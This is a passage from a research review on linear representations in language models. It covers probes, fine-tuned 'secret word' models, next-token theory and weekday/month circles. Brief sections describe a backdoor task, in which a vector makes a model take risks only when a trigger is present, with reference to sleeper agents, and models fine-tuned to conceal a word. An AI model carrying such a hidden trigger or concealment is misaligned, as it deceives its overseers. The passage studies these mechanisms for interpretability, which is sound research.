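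Other results fit the hypothesis less well. For the codenamed functions, an obvious candidate for the vector is the hidden state for the real function minus the hidden state for its codename. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this candidate, and they also varied considerably between training runs. Several directions can evidently produce the same behaviour, so the success of one doesn't show how the original model represents the concept.

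The study also doesn't compare supervised probes before and after training, so its evidence on linearity is only indirect. Restricting LoRA to one layer may have favoured simple solutions. When LoRA could change every layer, it performed much worse on the codename tasks, probably because it overfitted.

The backdoor task suggests how a constant vector could make a concept salient. The model had to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and play safe otherwise. Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still learned to behave differently in the two cases and was almost always right on new prompts of the same kind. It couldn't report that it had a backdoor, but neither could a model trained with LoRA.

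Attention could explain how an unconditional vector produces conditional behaviour. In a transformer, each token's hidden state determines how much information it takes from each earlier token. Suppose the trigger token supplies a value of 10 along a "take risks" direction and other tokens supply 0. If the last token gives the trigger token 1% of its attention, the trigger moves the last hidden state by 0.1. If adding the vector raises that share to 60%, the trigger moves it by 6. If nothing else varies along that direction, a linear probe could detect the trigger in both cases, but the trigger's contribution to the variance is 3,600 times larger in the second.

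Wang and colleagues found preliminary support for this account. When they restored the original attention queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working. This mechanism would need no new representation of the trigger to produce the kind of salience that Anthropic observed in the middle layers of its sleeper agents, but Anthropic's tests don't show whether the sleeper agents work this way.

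The idea that fine-tuning mostly strengthens what a model already has predates current model organisms. *What Happens to BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant and colleagues, 2020) examined the effects of fine-tuning on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapted to new tasks by training it with a classification head. Minder and colleagues cite this paper and later studies for the conclusion that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers and enhances existing circuits. If training with a head changes little below the top layers, probes on the middle layers mostly measure a form that the concept already had. But a large change in a layer could mean that the concept became more prominent, more linear or both, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

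### Secret words and the identity of the model

Secret-word models seem to offer clearer evidence of linearity, since linear probes identify the planted word almost perfectly. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret, four for each of five words. Some copies gave helpful hints, while others usually refused to talk about the word. A linear probe then identified the word, or recognised the original model, from the average hidden state over a response. It was 98.3% to 100% accurate at all three depths tested, against a chance level of 16.7%. It was just as accurate when the prompt was a question like "What is 15 times 27?"

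These scores may partly reflect the probe's ability to recognise individual models. It was trained and tested on different responses from the same 20 copies. If each copy adds its own constant vector to its hidden states, and these vectors stand out from ordinary variation, a linear probe can identify each copy. It could then learn any assignment of words to copies, even a random one, for the same reason that a probe can fit coin-flip labels when there are few points and many dimensions. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that their main test can't show whether the probe detects the word or the copy's vector.

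The probes' success across prompts and training set-ups is more convincing. Some of these tests used differently trained copies, so the probes must have picked up something common to copies with the same word. But the copies shared much of their training data, and the tests left out the unrelated prompts, so the common signal could come partly from the style or content of the hints.

Bersia and Gaintseva also applied the logit lens to the average difference between each copy's hidden states and the original model's, with less uniform results. In copies that gave hints, the secret word ranked high when the user asked for a hint. In copies that refused, the word was sometimes no easier to find than in a comparison with shuffled labels, especially when the prompt was unrelated. So a supervised probe can separate the models even when the word isn't prominent in the directions that the unembedding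 uses for it.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found secret words without using them to choose which regions of hidden states to examine. It studied 21 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each with its own secret word, while they played a hint game. It took hidden states from two fixed formatting tokens at the start of each reply, so the secret word was never the token at those positions. It then grouped these states into regions and kept the regions that contained states from the fine-tuned model but none from the original. For each region, it ranked the vocabulary by how similar each token's embedding was to the region's average.

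In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one region, and in 12 it ranked first. This is good evidence that the word was more prominent than in the original model. It provides little evidence about linearity, because the search compared two models instead of fitting a probe. The models were also playing the game at the time, which would favor a strong representation of the word.

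A more flexible method can fail to find a word that is linearly decodable. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the hidden states of a secret-word model made it worse at finding that word, although they had expected it to become a specialist in the word. For the hint-giving copies trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same word.

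The information still reached the oracles. When the copies gave hints, linear probes on the oracles' own late hidden states identified the word about 93% of the time, whichever copy the oracle had trained on. A possible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a signal present in every training example, because such a signal doesn't help it answer one question differently from another.

None of these tests shows whether fine-tuning changed the form in which the model represents a secret word. Qwen3-8B had no secret word to decode before fine-tuning, so running the same probe on it would not be a fair comparison. A better control would be to tell the original model in its prompt to keep "moon" or "leaf" secret, then fit linear and nonlinear probes to its hidden states. If the linear probe did as well on the prompted model as on the fine-tuned copies, the planted word's linear form would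 come from ordinary pretraining.

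## Whether natural concepts are under the same pressure

Ordinary pretraining also trains a model through a linear readout, the unembedding, so it could make a concept linear for the same reason a classification head does. The objection's fourth premise, that natural concepts are under no pressure to be linear, is therefore false for any concept that directly determines the next token. The premise is more plausible for concepts that only slightly affect the next token, or that the model uses only in intermediate steps.

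### Concepts that decide the next token

Suppose a text ends with "The ruler of a kingdom is a". If *h* is the final hidden state after rescaling and each **w** is a token's row in the unembedding, then

ln [*p*(king) / *p*(queen)] = (**w**(king) − **w**(queen)) · *h*

The right side is a weighted sum of the hidden state's components. If the model correctly predicts which word is more likely, a linear probe with these weights can recover whether the text points to a man or a woman, just as a linear probe could recover a planted label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this formulation applies only to the hidden state just before the unembedding.

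Next-token training differs from training on labels in that the same context can have several correct continuations, whereas a labelled example has one correct answer. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) includes the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which could continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" but not with "run". Thrampoulidis analyses how gradient descent changes the unembedding when the hidden states are fixed and have enough dimensions to fit the training data. The difference in score between two tokens that both follow a context settles at the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. If "doctor" is three times as common as "lawyer" in that context, its score ends up ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher. Tokens that never follow the context would need a probability of zero, which no finite score can give, so their scores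 keep falling throughout training.

The wrong answer to a planted yes-or-no label is like a token that never follows, so training keeps pushing the scores of the right and wrong answers apart. When a natural concept only shifts the odds between possible words, training pushes their scores toward a finite gap. A linear probe can read both concepts, but the planted one may become more salient. The claim about salience is an extrapolation, because Thrampoulidis kept the hidden states fixed, and larger weights alone could produce larger scores.

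### Why one concept might have one direction

The loss doesn't obviously require a concept to have the same direction everywhere. The vectors **w**(king) − **w**(queen) and **w**(man) − **w**(woman) could point in unrelated directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why they might become parallel.

They assume that yes-or-no concepts underlie every text. A context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves others open, and every combination of values has its own next token. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the person is royal but leaves their sex open until the next token is "king" or "queen".

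The first reason applies to independent concepts. If a person's sex is independent of everything else, the log-odds of the male word against the female word should be the same for royals and commoners in every context that leaves the sex open. The two difference vectors then have the same dot product with the hidden state of each such context, so they can differ only by a vector perpendicular to all of those hidden states.

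The second reason comes from gradient descent and doesn't require independence. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with three concepts and two contexts. The first context fixes the first concept at 1, the second fixes it at 0, and both leave the other two concepts open. Let **v** be the weights of the token (1, 1, 1) minus those of the token (0, 1, 1). In the first context, (0, 1, 1) is impossible, so **v** must have a large positive dot product with that context's hidden state. In the second context, the dot product must be large and negative because (1, 1, 1) is impossible.

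The vector **v** is therefore a linear classifier with two training examples, and many directions would classify both correctly. Gradient descent on the theorem's exponential loss gradually turns **v** toward the direction with the widest margin. If the two hidden states are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), this direction is (1, 0), even if **v** starts at (0.3, 2). The difference between the tokens (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) has the same two training examples, so it ends up pointing the same way.

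This theorem assumes the contexts' hidden states are fixed and covers only one part of next-token training. Another theorem shows that if the hidden states are trained too, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the hidden states also differ along the shared direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, where the hidden states and unembedding were trained together, the average cosine similarity between a concept's difference vectors was at least 0.97.

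However, the theory treats each hidden state as a list of numbers that training can set freely, while a transformer has to compute it from the text. The theory also assumes that the next token reveals the value of every concept, which is true of a planted label by design but usually not of a speaker's insincerity. Jiang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 on French and Spanish sentences. The average difference between the hidden states for the two languages aligned better with related word-level differences than with unrelated ones, but the alignment was weaker than in the simulations.

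### Hidden states as mixtures of log-probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that the next token reveals every concept. Let *c* be a combination of concept values, *x* the context and *y* the next token, and suppose that *x* and *y* are related only through the concepts. Bayes' rule then gives, for every *c*,

ln *p*(*y*|*x*) = ln *p*(*y*|*c*) + ln *p*(*c*|*x*) − ln *p*(*c*|*x*, *y*)

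The next step is to average both sides over *c*, weighting each combination by its probability given the token *y*. The first term on the right then no longer depends on the context. The second becomes a weighted sum of the concepts' log-probabilities given the context, and the third is a correction that depends on both the context and the token. Since differences between the model's log-probabilities for tokens are linear in the final hidden state, we can solve for it:

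*h* = *A* × (log-probabilities of the concepts given the context) + constant − correction

Here *A* is a fixed matrix. Without the correction, the final hidden state would be a linear mixture of concept log-probabilities. The theorem implies that the correction is negligible if the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, and if different tokens go with nearly the same concepts. The theorem also requires two technical conditions. *Concept Component Analysis* makes the stronger assumption that the context alone almost determines the concepts.

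We can calculate the correction in a small example. Suppose half of all speakers are insincere. An insincere speaker continues a sentence with "frankly" 60% of the time and "actually" 40% of the time, and a sincere speaker does the reverse. The table gives the score difference between the two words that a perfect model would need, and the value from the linear term alone.

| Probability that the speaker is insincere, given the context | Correct score difference | Linear term alone |
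|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.40 | 1.38 |

The correct difference cannot exceed ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, but the linear term increases without limit, so the correction grows as the context becomes clearer. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the tokens to differ less and less in the concepts they go with. But those differences are the weights in the linear term, so the requirement tends to shrink that term too.

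A linear probe would still work in this example, because the correct score difference is a weighted sum of the hidden state and rises with the probability of insincerity. But the signal is faint, because the score difference varies by at most 0.81 between a certainly sincere speaker and a certainly insincere one, while the gap between the scores for a planted "insincere" label would keep growing during training.

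To test the theory on real models, Liu and colleagues used word pairs for 27 concepts, such as male versus female. For each concept, they computed a difference vector from the hidden states of the paired words and fitted a linear classifier to the same hidden states. In models from the Llama and Pythia families, each difference vector lined up with its own concept's classifier and much less with the other 26.

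The result matches the theory's prediction, but a classifier fitted to pairs that differ along a vector will tend to point along that vector anyway. Changing a single word is also enough to express any of the 27 concepts, so the test leaves out concepts like insincerity, for which the fourth premise is more plausible.

### The linear-interface theorem

Saurez and colleagues argue from the architecture instead of the loss. Attention passes information between tokens through a linear map, the value-output map, and the unembedding is also linear. Their theorem is that any feature communicated through such a map must occupy the same subspace of the hidden state in every context.

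By definition, a feature is "communicable" only if some weighted sum of the map's output is the same whenever the feature has the same value. Because the map is linear, this sum is also a weighted sum **w** · *h* of the original hidden state. Two contexts with the same feature value therefore have the same **w** · *h*, so their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to **w**.

The conclusion nearly restates the assumption, because if a weighted sum can recover a feature, there is a fixed direction along which to read it. This explains why a linear readout for "France" can work on both "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille", but it doesn't show that models must make every concept readable this way. The definition of "communicable" is even stricter than linear decodability. A probe that scores one baking text 4 and another 7 can classify both correctly, but the scores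 would have to be equal for "baking" to count as communicable through that probe.

Linear maps don't force concepts into a linear form either, since a linear map can copy a hidden state unchanged. For example, attention can use a linear map to copy the two inputs of an XOR to a later token, where an MLP layer computes the XOR. No linear probe could read the XOR before that layer.

A second argument in the paper is a better reason to expect natural concepts to be linear. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the tokens' weights can't all be perpendicular to each other. If tokens share attributes and each context involves only a few of those attributes, an efficient unembedding builds each token's weights from shared attribute vectors. The weights for "dog" and "cat" would then both include a mammal vector, and predicting any mammal word would train that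 vector. Many tokens can therefore put pressure on a natural concept to be linear, even if none of them is its label.

In experiments by Saurez and colleagues, some concepts seem to fit this account better than others. They took the hidden states of class names such as "France", subtracted their average, and used the results as probe directions without any training. They then classified phrases that never name the class, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With the best attention head in Llama 3 8B, they correctly classified 84% of animals and 83% of countries but only 52% of emotional sentences. Guessing would be right 17% to 20% of the time. All three results overstate how well a typical head does, because they come from the best one.

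When the researchers scored each emotion name by the probability the model gave it, accuracy was 68%. The model therefore had information about emotions that the name-based directions missed. Emotions could still be linear along other directions. Supervised probes could have tested this, but the paper leaves them out because they tended to overfit.

### Concepts that a model uses without outputting them

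The unembedding reads only what bears on the next token. A model may also represent concepts that help it compute something else, and the later attention and MLP layers read these.

An MLP layer first computes a weighted sum of the hidden state for each neuron. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer therefore has only as many linear probes as neurons, far fewer than the concepts a hidden state can hold in a linearly accessible form. They conclude that each layer probably does more than extract individual features. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum, so the layer can use a concept that its input doesn't encode linearly.

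The XOR of the model's answer *a* and the true answer *b*, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", is 1 exactly when the model's answer is wrong. One neuron can compute max(0, *a* − *b*) and another max(0, *b* − *a*). Their sum is the XOR, and the layer can use it to lower the score of "certainly", for example.

Attention can use a concept that isn't linear in any hidden state. To set how much information a token takes from an earlier one, a transformer multiplies numbers computed from the two hidden states. Suppose each token stores its speaker as 1 or −1. The product is 1 if both tokens have the same speaker and −1 otherwise. Neither hidden state contains "same speaker" on its own, and a linear probe on both together would fail as it does on XOR. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not hold for features used this way.

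But a concept can be linear without direct pressure from the unembedding. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a seven-layer model of the board game Othello. A linear probe at the fourth layer distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy, although the model outputs moves, not stone colours. The survey also reports that linear probes for time and position in language models stop improving about halfway through the layers. The board and the date still affect later predictions, so the loss may shape their representations indirectly, through the later layers.

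### Pressure on one distinction or on many

Even when a concept affects the next token, text often mixes it with other concepts, while a planted label isolates it. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated how much this matters in a linear network, which has no nonlinear steps. Their inputs have two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape and colour. In the hidden states, one vector leads from the average red circle to the average red square, and another from the average blue circle to the average blue square. The cosine similarity between these vectors measures how well shape keeps the same direction when the colour changes. At the end of training, this alignment is

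(1 − √(*ν*ᵢₙ*ν*ₒᵤₜ)) / (1 + √(*ν*ᵢₙ*ν*ₒᵤₜ))

Each *ν* is how strongly the data vary with the XOR of shape and colour, divided by how strongly they vary with shape itself. *ν*ᵢₙ is this ratio for the inputs and *ν*ₒᵤₜ for the training targets.

If experimenters train the network on separate labels for shape and colour, the targets have no XOR part, so *ν*ₒᵤₜ is 0 and the alignment is 1 whatever the inputs look like. But words often name a combination of concepts. "King", "queen", "prince" and "princess" each combine a sex with a generation. If the targets are four such words, each with its own output, *ν*ₒᵤₜ is 1.

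The next table applies the formula with *ν*ᵢₙ = 0.25. The last column gives the error of a shape probe fitted only to red inputs and tested on blue ones, assuming the averages for squares and circles are four standard deviations apart.

| Training targets | *ν*ₒᵤₜ | Final alignment | Error on the other colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for each concept | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| Some mixing of the concepts | 0.25 | 0.6 | 12% |
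| One word for each combination | 1 | 0.33 | 25% |

Separate labels thus make a probe transfer much better to a context it wasn't fitted on, but they have much less effect on whether shape is linearly decodable. In the last case, a probe fitted to both colours would have an error of only about 5% if the noise is the same in all directions.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The formula assumes a squared-error loss. For the usual softmax loss, the theorems by Jiang and colleagues predict parallel directions even when words name combinations. Yang and colleagues also found that in networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear function, alignment depends less on the targets and more on the inputs.

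### Measuring the pressure on natural concepts

The Pythia study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to measuring this pressure directly. At each layer and checkpoint, they computed the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the hidden state and measured what share of the squared gradient lay in the subspace that a linear probe uses to read a concept. In the smaller model, hidden states have 1,024 dimensions and the part-of-speech probe uses a 15-dimensional subspace, so a random subspace of that size would contain about 1.5% of the squared gradient on average. If the probe's subspace contains 3%, the squared gradient is twice as concentrated there as expected by chance. They then compared this factor with the one for a control task.

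The results for the smaller model differ widely between concepts. The table gives the median over layers and checkpoints from training step 64 onward, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Concept | Concentration relative to the control |
|---|---|
| How common the token is overall | 2.0 |
| Part of speech | 1.3 |
| Type of named entity (person, organisation or place) | 1.3 |
| Meaning category of a noun | 1.15 |
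| Meaning category of a verb | 1.07 |
| Depth in the sentence's grammatical tree | 1.06 |

Among the five concepts about word statistics, those with more concentrated gradients were generally easier to read linearly. At the end of training, the best linear probe explained 89% of the variance in how common a token is. The lowest figure, 16%, was for how much the word two places back adds to the prediction once the word in between is known. That concept also had the lowest gradient concentration, 1.08. Rare word sequences may be hard for any probe to read, and the study fitted no nonlinear probes.

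The timing is also suggestive, but the result depends on how the pressure is dated. The first peak in concentration came before the steepest rise in linear decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. When the researchers instead dated the pressure by when half of its total had accumulated, it preceded the steepest rise for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model.

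A planted yes-or-no head gives a far more extreme value than those in the table. At the readout layer, the whole gradient of its loss lies along the head's weight vector. In a hidden state with 1,024 dimensions, that is 1,024 times the average share for a random direction. The comparison is loose because the table's figures are relative to a control and cover every layer. In earlier layers, the head's gradient would also spread over more directions.

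The study by Wang and colleagues doesn't prove that the loss makes concepts linear. A large gradient along a direction means small changes along it would affect the next-token loss, not that the model uses the concept. Because linear probes defined the subspaces, the measurements could also miss any part of a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly.

### A difference of degree

The fourth premise holds only in a weaker form. Natural concepts can be under less direct pressure to be linear than planted ones, and how much less depends on the concept. The difference is small for the number of a verb's subject (singular or plural), because the choice between "is" and "are" depends on it. The difference is larger for a speaker's insincerity, which may only slightly change the odds of many words. For a relation such as "same speaker", using the concept may lower the loss even if no weighted sum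 can recover it.

The contrast with natural concepts also depends on how the concept is planted. It is strongest with a classification head, which adds a readout for the concept that ordinary training lacks. Narrow fine-tuning on text adds no new readout, but nearly every training example bears on the same concept. To find out how much this increases the pressure, researchers could repeat the gradient measurement for one concept in the same model, first on ordinary text and then on the fine-tuning data.

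## Weekdays, months and numbers as features of more than one dimension

The objection's fifth premise, that scores on planted concepts overstate how well linear methods find natural ones, depends on how models represent natural concepts. Weekdays, months and numbers are the best-studied natural concepts that don't fit on a single direction. Models arrange them along circles and other curves, and researchers disagree about whether models compute with those curves. But each curve's coordinates are weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, so a linear probe can read them.

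### Features that no rotation can split

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes can split it into simpler parts. A split counts if the two parts are statistically independent, or if one of them is zero for some inputs and nonzero for the rest.

Noisy hidden states rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also defined two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a straight line. The band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from the line.

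For points spread evenly around a circle, the best band lies near the edge and holds about 22% of them. For seven equally common weekdays at exact positions on the circle, a line through two of the days holds 2/7, or 29%. If each day instead had its own direction, six of the seven days, or 86%, would be at zero along Tuesday's direction. The index therefore clearly distinguishes a circle from one direction per day. However, seven exact points are reducible under a strict reading of the definition because 2/7 of the inputs lie on a single line, so irreducibility is a matter of degree for a concept with only seven values.

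### How sparse autoencoders led to the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. A penalty during training keeps the number of vectors in each sum small.

Two perpendicular vectors and their opposites could rebuild any point on a circle, but most points would need two of them at once. The penalty is lower when the dictionary instead learns many vectors spread around the circle, so that one vector roughly matches each point. Neighbouring vectors then have a high cosine similarity. The researchers grouped dictionary vectors by this similarity, rebuilt the hidden states using one group at a time, and examined the shape of the resulting points.

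This procedure found ordered circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active. That strength also set the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues describe the full shape as a cone.

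When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by the two indices combined, the three groups with circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They couldn't explain why they found so few other interpretable examples. Models may have few such features, or the grouping method may miss them, particularly those that need more than two dimensions.

### Moving a weekday around its circle

A circle in the hidden states need not affect what the model does. To test whether it does, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They combined each of the seven days with offsets of one to seven days, giving 49 prompts, and each of the twelve months with offsets of one to twelve months, giving 144.

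| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 had the circles but did no better than guessing on the calendar problems, so having a circle isn't enough to calculate with it. The two larger models could do these problems but failed when the same sums were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

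The researchers then changed the starting day inside the two larger models. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the day's hidden state to the cosine and sine of its angle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the hidden state to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire hidden state. The effect faded at about layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token of the prompt.

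They also tested points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The sparse autoencoder's plane, found without weekday labels, worked nearly as well as the fitted one. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day in the fitted plane put the new answer's score 2.58 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.01 for the autoencoder's plane. The autoencoder's plane also worked two layers earlier, where the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

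These interventions show that the circle carries enough information about the day for the model to answer, but not what the later layers do with that information. The model could calculate by rotating around the circle, or it could use the circle only to record which day the prompt mentions.

### Base-10 addition where researchers expected rotation

Llama 3.1 8B appears to use the second approach. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, when asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February.

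The researchers located the calculation by training small sets of directions at different layers. If the directions capture the starting month, copying a hidden state's position along them from one prompt to another should change the answer as if the month had changed. At the final token, this worked in over 95% of cases just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after that MLP it mostly failed, but they could now swap the answer instead. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

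If the model were rotating around the month circle, the circle should be present where the calculation happens. Linear probes found the circle at the starting month's token throughout the layers. At the final token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

Copying hidden states between tasks gave more direct evidence. The researchers expected that copying the result of "6+8=" into any month prompt would make the model answer February. Such transfers succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. These transfers produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

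Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying the model's state for each sum into an addition prompt produced different numbers. The two sums would share a point on a month circle, so the model must distinguish them in some other way. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the copied state still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

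The addition uses circles with periods that follow the decimal system instead of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues fitted linear probes to hidden states from ordinary addition prompts to predict the sine and cosine of the sum's angle on circles of different periods. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of period 10, sums of 14 and 2 lie 0.4 and 0.2 of a turn from zero, although both correspond to February.

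The researchers could change the answers to calendar questions by moving the hidden state around these circles, using the probes fitted to ordinary addition. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that the model also stores the sum in other ways. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, did most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

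This result narrows the claim by Engels and colleagues that the calendar circle is the basic unit of these calculations. It doesn't contradict their interventions, which changed the day at its own token in early layers, before the model does any addition. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forward, so other models or tasks may still use rotation.

### A continuous ring or seven separate points

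Another disagreement is over whether points between the days have meaning. If the weekday circle is a continuous scale, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Monday's hidden state toward Sunday, and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday.

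In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used steering to test the space between days. They gave Llama 3.1 8B weekday questions, averaged the layer-28 hidden states for each answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's hidden state with points along the curve and recorded the probability of each day.

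Moving along the curve from Tuesday to Friday shifted the probability smoothly through Wednesday and Thursday, while moving in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight line, the combined probability of unrelated tokens sometimes exceeded that of any single day. In tests on weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along the straight line, by the paper's measure.

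Distances along the curve also matched differences in the model's answers better than straight-line distances did. For weekdays, the correlation with distances between output distributions was 0.99 along the curve and 0.89 along straight lines. For people's ages, which lie on an open curve, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

The ring's curvature may not fully explain the jumps, which suggest that the days also differ along directions outside the circle's plane. Suppose a linear head reads a perfect weekday circle of radius 1 with weights equal to ten times each day's coordinates. Halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, it gives Wednesday and Thursday a probability of about 40% each. If the seven days were instead equally far apart in six dimensions, it would give nearly all the probability to Tuesday and Friday. The nonlinear layers after layer 28 could also contribute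 to the jumps.

In the newest study, *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute the continuous interpretation. They steered the weekday token around a similar curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28, and the output changed in steps, barely moving near each weekday and changing rapidly in between. Little computation remains after layer 28, so small changes to the hidden state there carry over almost directly to the output. When the hidden state is changed at layer 2, the later layers can suppress some changes and amplify others.

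Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a small change at layer 2 alters the hidden state at layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. Earlier research had found that models are often less sensitive around hidden states that occur in normal use, so the minima suggest the model treats the seven days as separate states.

The strength of this evidence depends on the direction of the change. For changes along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between the days as at the days themselves. Averaged over all directions, the ratio was only 1.12. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was 1.34 along the ring and about 1 in other directions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal hidden states.

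They tested more directly what might lie between the days by giving Llama sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday", covering 22 clock hours and all seven days. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between the average hidden states for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Within the plane, the clock time shifted the day in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

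The small shifts within the plane also barely changed the model's predictions about time. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day up to halfway toward its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along the part of the late-minus-early direction that lay off the ring moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Clock time therefore has its own direction that affects the output, and a linear probe could read it.

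Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that ranged from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" to the reverse. As the sentences became more balanced, the hidden states moved towards the circle's centre but stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. A linear probe for one of the days would give a weaker score as the states moved inward.

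Weekdays were at first less clearly separated in natural text. In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the hidden states for the same day were scattered in the plane, typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Replacing the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracting the average of the seven hidden states, reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and revealed seven separate clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together instead of moving them around the circle.

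The shift matters for anyone who reads the day from the plane alone. If the scatter follows a bell curve in every direction, about a third of the original points fall on the wrong side of a boundary with a neighbouring day, compared with fewer than 1% after the subtraction. A probe applied to ordinary text can't subtract the hidden states of six sentences that aren't in the text, but it can use directions outside the plane.

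For weekdays, the evidence currently favours seven states arranged in a circle over a continuous scale of time. This finding may not extend to colours, ages or other concepts with intermediate values, because weekdays have only seven values.

### Circles from word statistics and compression

A model could learn a weekday or month circle without needing to calculate with it. As the discussion of contrastive losses showed, methods that learn word vectors from co-occurrence produce a circle if how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues also found that the circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. They removed every month-month entry from the co-occurrence table for English Wikipedia, which covered 25,000 words, and computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order.

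Other seasonal words explain this. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more often with "August". If *N* words vary with the season, they contribute about *N*² entries to the table. Removing the months' co-occurrences with each other changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, which hardly affects the main pattern when *N* is large. Karkada and colleagues could still recover the order of the year using only the months and a handful of highly seasonal words, but not when they replaced those seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

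Whether a network arranges features in a circle also depends on how many hidden dimensions it has. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows this with autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. In a toy example, twelve features had the same cyclic correlations as months. An autoencoder with fewer than six hidden dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs and used a nonlinear step to remove the resulting interference. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

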